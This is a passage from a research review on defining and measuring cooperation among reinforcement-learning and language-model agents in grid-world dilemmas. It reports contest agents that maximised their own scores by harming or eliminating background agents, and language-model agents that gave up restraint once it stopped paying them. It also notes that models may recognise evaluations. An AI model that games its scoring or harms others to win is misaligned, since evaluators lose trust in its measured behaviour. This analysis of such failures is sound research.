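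| How agents move | Clustering | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| They stay where they are | 0.97 | 2,199 |
| At random | 0.94 | 2,199 |
| Cooperators learn, defectors move at random | 24.7 | 1,759 |
| Both types learn | 7.9 | 1,977 |
| Both types learn, with a charge for crowding others | 1.06 | 2,203 |

Seeking resources was enough to make the cooperators cluster in the third condition, although they might appear to be seeking one another's company. Zhang and Zhao reduced the learned policies to a simple rule. On a poor patch with one richer neighbour, cooperators moved towards the richer side with probability 0.71 and away from it with probability 0.08. When the researchers made these two probabilities equal, the clusters disappeared in all 50 test runs, and welfare returned to about the level of random movement. Resource-seeking had lowered welfare because gathering on the same patches more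 than doubled the welfare lost to crowding, while the total benefit from the resource rose only slightly.

The charge in the last row reduces an agent's training reward by the harm its crowding does to others. Agents trained this way spread out, and their clustering and welfare ended up almost the same as those of agents that moved at random or never moved. These two measures therefore can't distinguish agents trained with the charge from agents that learned nothing.

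Zhang and Zhao also combined agents from different training runs. Replacing random defectors with learned ones reduced clustering from 11.0 to 7.9 among cooperators that had trained with learning defectors. Among cooperators that had trained with random defectors, the same learned defectors raised clustering from 24.7 to 45.6 and cut welfare from 1,759 to 883. The result of a single partner swap can therefore be misleading about how a policy affects others.

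### Giving way out of self-interest

Collision avoidance can produce behaviour that looks considerate. Reddi and Vinnicombe (2025), in *Deep Learning Agents Trained for Avoidance Behave Like Hawks and Doves*, trained two agents to cross a 64-by-64 grid. In one version they started on opposite sides, and in another their paths crossed at right angles. Each agent received a reward for reaching the far edge, a small penalty for every step, and a large penalty for a collision, which also ended the episode.

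Although the starting positions were symmetric, the agents learned different roles. One went straight across, while the other stepped aside or waited. Whichever agent happened to find the reward first during training became the one that went straight. Reddi and Vinnicombe compare the pair to the hawk and dove of a well-known model of animal conflict, and explain the roles by the order of three payoffs:

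$$r_s > r_a > r_d ,$$

where $r_s$ is the payoff for going straight without a collision, $r_a$ for avoiding the other agent, and $r_d$ for colliding. Against a partner that goes straight, an agent does better to avoid it. Against one that avoids, it does better to go straight. The pair is therefore at a Nash equilibrium.

The dove sacrifices nothing by giving way, because insisting would cause a collision. The hawk isn't defecting by Turner's definition either. If avoiding brings the same reward whatever the other agent does, two doves get $2r_a$ between them, while a hawk and a dove get the larger total $r_s + r_a$. In an orchard, a similar dove might walk around its partner and leave nearby apples uncollected, which a researcher could easily mistake for generosity. Pairing two hawks from separate training runs would show whether either can give way when it has to.

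### Help that nobody sees

An agent may also fail to help because it can't learn that helping works. In *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Malenfant and Richards built a grid world in which two agents each have a locked door but share one key. An agent gets a small reward for opening its own door, and both get a larger one if both doors open. For that to happen, the first agent to use the key has to drop it for the other. Agents see only the nine squares around them, and an agent that finds the key can't tell whether its partner left it there. The paper calls such help a hidden gift.

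The researchers tested nine learning algorithms, and agents trained with each one opened both doors less often than agents acting at random. Many of the agents almost stopped dropping the key. An agent that keeps the key after opening its door gains nothing from it and loses its part of the joint reward, so this behavior only looks selfish. Telling agents whether their door was open and whether they held the key didn't help. When the researchers also let agents see their own previous action, agents using a simple policy-gradient method, which directly adjusts the probability of each action, did much better than random. The other algorithms tested with this change still failed.

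The rewards were the same before and after, so a lack of incentive didn't cause the successful agents' earlier failure. This suggests testing for incompetence by giving agents better information without changing their rewards. If they start helping, their earlier behaviour was a poor guide to how they would treat a partner once they knew how to help.

Hidden gifts also limit reciprocity, because an agent can't return a favour it doesn't detect. In an orchard, B may find apples that A left for it and have no evidence that A was there.

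Where agents can see what their partners do, conditional behaviour is good evidence of reciprocity. Suppose A leaves apples when its partner does, stops when a greedy agent replaces that partner, and starts again when the old partner returns. This isn't quite conclusive, because greedy agents also make apples scarcer, and A may be responding to the scarcity. Researchers can check by deleting enough apples to create the same scarcity while the original partner behaves as usual. If A still leaves apples, it is probably responding to its partner's behaviour.

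But cooperation doesn't have to be conditional. An agent that receives part of its partner's reward can have a good reason to leave apples whatever the partner does. In evolutionary biology, *Social semantics* (West, Griffin and Gardner, 2007) lists reciprocity as one of many mechanisms that can sustain cooperation, alongside shared interests, punishment and kinship. A test that requires A to retaliate would exclude the most consistent cooperators.

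### Did the agents rely on each other?

Some researchers look for evidence that one agent made use of what another did. Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2026), in *Who is Helping Whom?*, count interdependencies, which are pairs of actions where one agent brings about a condition that the other's later action needs. If $\text{add}(a)$ is the set of facts that action $a$ makes true and $\text{pre}(a)$ the set of facts it requires, an earlier action $a_j$ by one agent and a later action $a_i$ by the other are interdependent when

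$$\text{add}(a_j) \subseteq \text{pre}(a_i) .$$

In the cooking game Overcooked, one player might put an onion on a counter and the other might pick it up. These two actions count as constructive if the onion ends up in a finished soup and the players haven't simply passed it back and forth.

Biswas and colleagues recruited 36 students, including five for a pilot, to play with four kinds of trained agent. In a kitchen where the players had to pass items to each other, the correlation between reward and constructive interdependence was 0.81. In a kitchen where one player could do everything, it was 0.19, and the agents ignored between 70% and 98% of the openings that people gave them, such as an onion on a shared counter. High reward in that kitchen was therefore poor evidence that the person and the agent had worked together. A team with low interdependence can still perform as well as one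 with more. In the second kitchen, two kinds of agent earned the same reward of 120 when paired with copies of themselves, one with about ten constructive interdependencies and the other with about two.

The measure is less useful for restraint. B can pick an apple only if there is one on the tile, but when A leaves an apple there, it doesn't create that condition, because the apple was already there. B's whole harvest could depend on A's restraint and the count would still be zero. A researcher could detect this dependence by replacing A's restraint with other behavior and measuring what B loses, but would have to choose that behavior.

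### Does cooperation require intention?

West and colleagues define cooperation as behaviour that benefits another individual and that natural selection favours at least partly because of that benefit. An elephant's dung feeds dung beetles, but elephants don't produce it for that reason, so it isn't cooperation. Two species of bacteria that live on each other's waste aren't cooperating either, but they would be if one evolved to produce more waste because this helped the other, which then produced more in return.

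Claims of restraint can fail under this definition. Wynne-Edwards argued in the 1960s that animals limit their births so that their group doesn't run out of food. According to West and colleagues, later field studies found that animals were reproducing at the rate that maximised their own lifetime success. Similarly, an agent that leaves apples in an orchard for its own future harvest may feed its partner only as a by-product.

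When the definition is applied to a trained network, training has to take the place of natural selection. If A is an independent learner, the benefit to B can shape A's policy only if it also increases A's reward, for example because a well-fed B leaves A's patch alone. If A receives part of B's reward, training directly favours helping B. To test whether B's benefit shaped A's behaviour, a researcher could train A again in an orchard where B can't reach the apples that A leaves, while keeping their value to A the same. If A still learns to leave them, B's benefit wasn't needed to produce the behaviour.

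A definition based on training history could give different labels to two networks with identical parameters, if one learned to leave apples because B benefited and the other because doing so increased its own later harvest. No test of the finished networks could tell them apart. This is acceptable for a biologist who wants to explain why a behaviour exists, but less helpful to someone who has to predict what a network will do next.

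Kleiman-Weiner, Ho and colleagues (2016), in *Coordinate to cooperate or compete*, instead infer intention from the moves themselves. In their games, two people move around a grid, each move costs 1 point, and reaching one's own goal earns 10. The round ends when either player reaches a goal, so both can score only if they arrive on the same turn. No single move means "cooperate", so the researchers define cooperation as a way of planning. A cooperative player works out what a single agent controlling both players would do to maximise

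$$U_G = wU_1 + (1-w)U_2$$

and then carries out its own part. $U_1$ and $U_2$ are the players' payoffs, and $w$ is the weight on the first. A competitive player maximises its own payoff given what it expects the other to do. The model uses Bayes' rule to judge which kind of planning better explains a player's past moves, then predicts what the pair will do next.

About 50 pairs played each of four games for 30 rounds. The model's predictions of how often each pair would reach their goals together correlated with the actual results at 0.96 or higher. In the two games that were social dilemmas, the correlation was at most 0.45 for versions of the model with only one kind of planning. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues note that intentions can remain ambiguous in games where the players' interests coincide, because both may reach their goals by luck. In a social dilemma, joint success is much stronger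 evidence of cooperative planning.

For a trained network, a high probability of cooperative planning would mean that the cooperative planner predicts its moves better than the competitive one. It wouldn't show that the network plans or represents its partner's reward. The result also depends on which explanations the researcher includes. Suppose a cooperative planner would leave a given apple with probability 0.9 and a competitive one with probability 0.1, and an agent leaves 8 apples out of 10. If both explanations start out equally likely, the odds in favour of cooperation become $9^6$ to 1, or more than 500,000 to 1. If the researcher adds a clumsy agent that misses each apple with probability 0.8, and all three explanations start out equally likely, the probability of cooperation falls to 39% and the probability of clumsiness is 61%.

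Researchers who watch recordings of their agents need to be especially careful about inferring restraint, because people perceive intentions and goals in the movement of simple shapes (Cheng, Main and colleagues, 2025, *Spontaneous social coordination through visually grounded theory-of-mind*). Even a coloured square moving around an orchard can look greedy or polite.

If conditions stay the same and an evaluator only wants to know whether an agent will leave its partner enough to eat, there is a strong case that intention doesn't matter. A clumsy agent that leaves enough is as good as a generous one, and West and colleagues caution that classifying behaviour isn't always the most useful thing to do. If conditions may change, the evaluator also needs to know how the agent's effects would change, because a clumsy agent may improve with more training, and one that conserves apples may start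 stripping patches when a greedy neighbour arrives. The evaluator can measure these effects by running the agent with different partners and apple densities and counting the apples gained or lost, without deciding what the agent intended.

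## Where do the criteria disagree, and how should a study choose one?

An evaluator who judges behaviour by its effects rather than its intention still has to decide which effects count as cooperation. We can see how much this decision matters by applying the main criteria to the same behaviours over ten rounds in the two-patch orchard, where a patch refills only if at least 2 apples remain.

### Seven behaviours and four tests

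Suppose a researcher sets three thresholds. Agents pass the territory rule if their range overlap, the degree to which they spend time in the same places, is at most 10%. They pass the share rule if neither takes more than 55% of the apples collected. They pass the total rule if together they collect at least 90% of the 44 apples this orchard can yield. An agent that isn't collecting waits outside the patches, and this area counts as a third place when calculating overlap.

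By Turner's definition, an agent defects if it gains while lowering the group total. Both changes are measured against a reference profile, so the table applies the definition only to the two raids, with separate patches as the reference.

| Behaviour | Apples for A and B | Range overlap | Larger share | Total, as % of 44 | Turner's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate patches: each takes 2 a round at home | 20 and 20 | 0%, pass | 50%, pass | 91%, pass | Reference |
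| Shared patches: each takes 1 a round from both | 20 and 20 | 100%, fail | 50%, pass | 91%, pass | – |
| Alternate rounds: one takes 2 from both patches while the other waits | 20 and 20 | 100%, fail | 50%, pass | 91%, pass | – |
| Timid pair: each takes 1 a round at home | 10 and 10 | 0%, pass | 50%, pass | 45%, fail | – |
| Monopoly: A takes 2 a round from both patches while B waits | 40 and 0 | 0%, pass | 100%, fail | 91%, pass | – |
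| Early raid: separate patches, but A also takes 2 of B's apples in round 1 | 22 and 2 | 5%, pass | 92%, fail | 55%, fail | Defection |
| Late raid: the same, but in round 10 | 22 and 20 | 5%, pass | 52%, pass | 95%, pass | No defection |

Each rule counts five of the seven behaviours as cooperative, so a study that reported only the percentage of cooperative behaviours would report 71% whichever rule it used. But each rule picks out a different set of five. The share rule and the total rule classify five of the seven behaviours the same way, while the territory rule matches each of them on only three.

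The territory rule does worst here. It fails two harmless behaviors, sharing both patches and alternating rounds, but passes the early raid, which destroys a patch. The raid passes because it is confined to the first of ten rounds. Even if A spent that whole round in B's patch, the overlap would be exactly 10%, which the rule allows.

The timid pair passes the share rule because both agents get equally little, though they leave half of what they could safely take. The monopoly passes the total rule because the total doesn't depend on who eats the apples. The late raid passes every rule, which seems right because B loses nothing.

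A could be following the same policy in both the monopoly and the early raid, taking 2 apples from each patch whenever it can. If B waits outside, A finishes with 40 and B with 0. If B harvests at home, B's patch dies in round 1, and A finishes with 22 and B with 2. The total rule therefore gives A's policy opposite labels depending on what B does.

A study could require agents to pass both the share rule and the total rule. Separate patches, shared patches, alternate rounds and the late raid would then pass, and the other cases would fail. This works here because A and B are equally able, but a faster agent could fail the combined rule for eating apples that would otherwise have rotted.

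### Which verdicts depend on the threshold?

The verdicts of the total rule are fragile on one side. Four of the behaviours yield 40 apples, which is 90.9% of the maximum. If the researcher raises the threshold from 90% to 91%, all four fail, and the only cooperative behaviour left is a raid. This happens because the maximum of 44 includes stripping both patches in the last round. Over $N$ rounds, careful agents collect $4N$ apples and the maximum is $4N+4$, so they reach

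$$\frac{N}{N+1}$$

of it. With 100 rounds that is 99%, and the problem almost disappears. Lowering the threshold, on the other hand, changes nothing until it falls below 55%, when the early raid passes.

The threshold depends as much on the reference total as on the percentage. Nobody knows the best possible total in a large grid world, so researchers may use the total that trained agents collect instead, as Willis and colleagues did. If the trained agents in this orchard had learned to collect only 26 apples, the 90% threshold would be 23.4, and the early raid would pass with 24.

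Any limit on the larger share from 53% to 91% gives the same verdicts. With a limit of exactly 50%, the late raid would fail, although B has lost nothing. The territory rule gives the same verdicts for any overlap limit from 5% to 99%, and below 5% both raids fail, so no limit separates the ruinous raid from the harmless one. This rule is the least sensitive to its limit but gives the worst verdicts. A study that checks sensitivity therefore still needs a reason to think that its measure tracks cooperation.

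Raids in the middle of the episode are more sensitive. If A raids in round $t$, it finishes with 22 apples and B with $2t$, so A's share is

$$\frac{22}{22+2t} .$$

With the thresholds above, raids in rounds 1 to 8 fail both the share rule and the total rule, and raids in rounds 9 and 10 pass both. Turner's test gives the same results. But this agreement depends on the thresholds. With a share limit of 60%, the raid in round 8 passes, although A gains 2 apples and B loses 4. With a total threshold of 80%, the raids in rounds 7 and 8 pass.

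The choice of definition also mattered in Meylahn and Schäfer's simulations, where their formula for predicting cooperation did much better under some definitions than others. Rounds in which only one agent cooperated were most common near the formula's boundary and where it predicts cooperation. The agents spent equal time as exploiter and exploited, and alternating between these roles earned them more reward than constant mutual defection. That is a reason to call the alternation cooperative, like taking turns in the orchard, but a definition that requires mutual cooperation excludes it.

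When Meylahn and Schäfer labelled the agents' strategies instead of their moves, the formula scored about 0.91 to 0.92 out of 1. This labelling also required a judgment about grim trigger, which here cooperates only after both players have cooperated. Its rule looks cooperative, but they classed it as uncooperative because the learners occasionally make random moves, and after one of these a pair using it mostly defects.

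### Choosing before the results are in

Every one of the seven behaviours passes at least one of the three rules. A researcher who chose a rule after training could therefore call any of them cooperative. The procedure below makes this harder:

1. Show that the world is a social dilemma, for example with a Schelling diagram. Where agents differ in ability or reward, check the payoff inequalities for each agent, as *Fairness over Equality* does.
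2. Write down the criterion, its thresholds and its reference point before training.
3. Report the continuous scores for every run, and leave behaviour between two thresholds unlabelled.
4. Repeat the labelling with other thresholds, episode lengths and, for overlap, cell sizes.
5. Test the trained agents with partners they have never met.

A study should use the criterion that fits its claim. The group's total harvest suits a claim that agents can keep a shared stock productive. Supporting a claim about fairness requires each agent's harvest, and supporting a claim about harm requires an estimate of what the others would have collected if the agent had acted differently. Range overlap mainly supports claims about where agents go.

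Leaving a middle range unlabelled, as Leibo and colleagues did in 2017, loses little information. Suppose a share of up to 55% counts as cooperative and a share above 65% as defecting. Raids in rounds 6, 7 and 8 then get no label, but a reader who has the scores can still see that B lost 8, 6 and 4 apples in them.

*M3-BENCH* (2026), which tests language-model agents in mixed-motive games, reports a set of indicators alongside the usual cooperation rate. One of them is the efficiency gap,

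$$\Delta = \frac{W^* - W}{W^* - W_{\text{ref}}} ,$$

where $W$ is the group's payoff, $W^*$ the best attainable and $W_{\text{ref}}$ a baseline. If the baseline in the orchard is the 8 apples that two greedy agents collect, the gap is 0.11 for separate patches, 0.56 for the early raid and 0.67 for the timid pair. The timid pair wastes more than the raid destroys, which a plain "fail" for both would hide.

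*M3-BENCH* also has an indicator for endgame opportunism in repeated games of known length. Defecting in the last round of a Prisoner's Dilemma hurts the partner, but a last-round raid in the orchard doesn't, so researchers who adapt this indicator should also check how much the partner lost.

### A criterion fixed in advance

Hao, Yue and colleagues (2026) followed much of this procedure in *After Cooperation Is Learned*. They asked whether agents that already cooperate keep cooperating as training continues, and they preregistered a criterion for each of two worlds.

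In CleanUp-lite, two agents on a five-by-four grid harvest apples, clean a river and can zap each other. A policy counts as cooperative if, averaged over 64 episodes, the pair earns a joint reward of at least 5, collects at least 5 apples and keeps pollution at or below 3.16. In MinEx, two agents produce and trade goods. Cooperation there must meet five conditions, including that each agent specialises in what it produces best and that the exchange is reasonably balanced.

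The researchers started from policies that met the criterion. At regular intervals they froze the current policy and tested it without further learning. They declared cooperation lost only after five failed tests in a row, which makes it unlikely that a stable policy is counted as a loss through bad luck. If such a policy has a 5% chance of failing each test, independently, it will almost certainly fail at least one of 200 tests, but the chance that it fails five in a row anywhere in those 200 is below 1 in 10,000. However, a policy could fail four of every five tests indefinitely and never be counted as a loss.

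Many algorithms train a critic, which predicts future reward, alongside the policy, and the two often share layers of a neural network. In their experiment, Hao and colleagues compared agents whose critic could change the shared layers, agents whose critic couldn't, and agents without a critic. They also multiplied the training rewards by constants between 0.25 and 4, which doesn't change the game's incentives, and always tested the agents with the original rewards. The table gives the runs that lost cooperation at the largest multiple under SGD and Adam, two standard methods of updating the network.

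| World and update method | Critic changes shared layers | Critic can't change them | No critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| CleanUp-lite, SGD | 11 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| MinEx, Adam | 60 of 60 | 4 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| CleanUp-lite, Adam | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| MinEx, SGD | None | None | None |

Learned cooperation can disappear even when the game hasn't changed. Whether it does depends on the combination of critic, update method and environment. A label applies only to the policy tested at that point in training, so agents that keep learning have to be tested again.

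Requiring five failures in a row also affects the result. In the first row of the table, 18 of the 20 runs whose critic could change the shared layers failed at least one test, but only 11 failed five in a row. Hao and colleagues report both figures, so readers can see how much the definition matters.

All three conditions in their criterion for CleanUp-lite describe the pair, so a pair would pass even if one agent did all the cleaning and the other ate every apple. The pollution limit is the median from a calibration study and replaced an earlier limit of 3.59. Fixing it before the final runs prevents the researchers from adjusting it to suit the results, but relabelling those runs with the older limit would show whether the choice mattered. The cooperative starting policy in this world learned by imitating a scripted teacher, so the result may not apply to agents that discovered cooperation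 themselves.

### Partners the agents have never met

Swapping an agent's partners can help diagnose why it holds back, and shows whether a label still applies outside the group in which the agent trained. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) presents more than 80 tests of whether behavior carries over to new partners. Each test puts the agents under evaluation, called focal agents, in a world where they were allowed to train, with background agents they never trained with.

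In resident mode, focal agents are the majority and have to cope with a few strangers. In visitor mode they are the minority and may have to fit in with the strangers' conventions. The main score is the average reward of the $m$ focal agents,

$$\bar{R} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i \,\in\, \text{focal}} \mathbb{E}[R_i] ,$$

which leaves out what the background agents receive. Agents trained to maximise the group's reward often coped worse with strangers than agents trained on their own reward. This matters for studies that use agents trained on the group total as their standard of cooperation, as Guo and colleagues did in SocialJax. Such agents may cooperate well only with one another.

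A universalization test fills every place with copies of one policy to see what would happen if everyone behaved that way. Suppose two copies start in different patches of the orchard and each treats its starting patch as home. Two early raiders strip both patches and get 4 apples each, while two late raiders get 22 each, the best possible result. Two copies of the monopolist also get 4 each, because its policy works only if the partner stays away. But turn-taking also does badly on this test, because two copies that both harvest in odd rounds and rest in even ones will strip the orchard in round 1. Leibo and colleagues penalise fixed roles deliberately, since an agent that has learned only one role may be useless in a new group.

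*Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 contest in which more than 600 participants submitted agents for four worlds. The organisers tested the final entries of 23 teams in 51 new scenarios, and eight teams beat the best earlier baseline. The organisers' working definition of cooperative intelligence was the ability to achieve one's goals in ways that also promote social welfare. They chose scenarios where an agent could do both, but ranked the teams only by focal reward, Melting Pot's main score.

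Teams that ranked high often left the background agents with low rewards. The winning approach used hand-written rules, including some for telling its own agents from others. In one recording, two focal agents eliminate the only background agent and then share the territory. A researcher who looked only at how those two shared the territory could easily call them cooperative.

Ranking by focal reward has the same weakness in the orchard. If A is the focal agent, it earns 22 apples with the early raid and 20 by staying home, so the raider ranks first. Trivedi and colleagues conclude that several measures of welfare would have discouraged antisocial entries. They also found that the two top teams did very well in a few worlds and badly in others, and suggest ranking teams separately in each world.

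The contest's successor tests language-model agents in situations described in words. In *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) propose scoring a focal agent by the proportion of agents in the scenario that play jointly cooperative strategies. This removes the incentive to earn more at the strangers' expense and avoids comparing one agent's payoff with another's. But the designers must already know which strategies are cooperative, and that is in dispute for agents that can only move and collect resources.

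Unfamiliar partners can also change a cooperative agent's behavior, and the change can differ between worlds. In the mixed group of language models that Guo and colleagues tested in OpenSocialJax, Claude Opus 5.5 gave up its restraint in the orchard but kept cooperating in the river-cleaning world. There, it detected that another agent never cleaned and did a growing share of the cleaning itself. The group collected more apples than any single-model team except a team of Opus agents. However, Opus earned far less than it had among copies of itself, and the models that cleaned least gained the most.

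The difference may arise because one agent can keep a river clean for all five agents but can't stop the other four from emptying an orchard. A study that tested Opus in only one of these worlds would have given it the wrong label for the other.

The label can also change among familiar partners. Teams of Opus agents kept the orchard alive longest in the second of five trials. From the third trial on, nearly all agents noted that saving apples didn't benefit them because the others would take them.

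### Measuring properties instead of playing games

In *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* (Cooperative AI Foundation, 2026), Cecilia Elena Tilli argues that another round of Prisoner's Dilemma experiments would be unlikely to help. She grants that simple games make behaviour easy to classify, but argues that their results are poor evidence about more complex settings, and that in complex games it is hard to separate cooperativeness from general reasoning ability. Language models also respond to how a game is worded, have probably met the classic games in training, and may recognise that they are being tested. Agents that are bad at pursuing their goals can appear cooperative, which could give false reassurance.

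The argument is about language models, and only part of it applies to the small networks in apple worlds, which were never trained on text about the Prisoner's Dilemma. The worry about incompetence applies to both, though it now seems less pressing for the strongest language models, since the Opus agents in OpenSocialJax explicitly worked out whether restraint would benefit them.

Tilli proposes measuring properties of agents that help predict how their interactions turn out. These include how heavily an agent discounts the future, whether it accepts a loss to benefit others, how well it predicts what they will do and how easily they can exploit it. Researchers would study how each property affects outcomes and, separately, how much of it a given agent has. They would then use simulated dilemmas to check whether agents with certain properties produce the predicted outcomes.

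Several of these properties apply to gatherers. A researcher could vary how quickly the apples regrow and find the point at which A stops leaving them, or measure how many apples A gives up for each extra apple that B gets. Properties that involve promises, threats or persuasion don't apply to agents that can't communicate.

The proposal still faces the problem of definition. To measure how much A gives up for B, a researcher needs to know what A would have collected otherwise, which requires the same kind of baseline as measuring harm. Tilli acknowledges that results may depend heavily on how researchers specify the properties. But a measured exchange rate between A's apples and B's is still easier to check in a new orchard than a verdict that A is cooperative.

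### One label or several scores?

A single label makes studies comparable. Leibo and colleagues chose one primary measure for Melting Pot to compare algorithms clearly and show which problems remain unsolved. With six scores and no order of priority, almost any algorithm can rank first on at least one. Some questions also require a yes-or-no judgment about whether agents are cooperating. For example, Hao and colleagues had to define when cooperation ended to measure how long it lasted.

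A label also lets a study make a simple claim that others can refute. "Agents trained this way meet the criterion in 18 of 20 runs" is easier to test than a page of graphs, provided that the study chose the criterion before seeing the results.

A single label hides why agents fail. The timid pair, the monopoly and the early raid all fail the rule that combines share and total, but the timid agents need to collect more, the monopolist needs to leave room for B, and the raider needs to stay out of B's patch until the last round. A single score also gives designers something to exploit, as the contest showed. Averaging several indicators into one number doesn't solve this. When an indicator doesn't apply to a game, *M3-BENCH* leaves it out and reweights the others, so equal overall scores in two games can combine different indicators.

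These arguments don't conflict much in practice, because a study can name one primary criterion in advance and publish the other scores next to it. Leibo and colleagues recommended something similar for practical applications two years before the contest, suggesting the background agents' average reward and the inequality among them as secondary measures. In the two-patch orchard, the group total and the smaller of the two harvests would distinguish the monopoly (40 and 0) from the peaceful pair (40 and 20). The study should also define its label by what it measured, such as "kept the total above 90% of the maximum", so that readers don't have to guess what "cooperative" meant.
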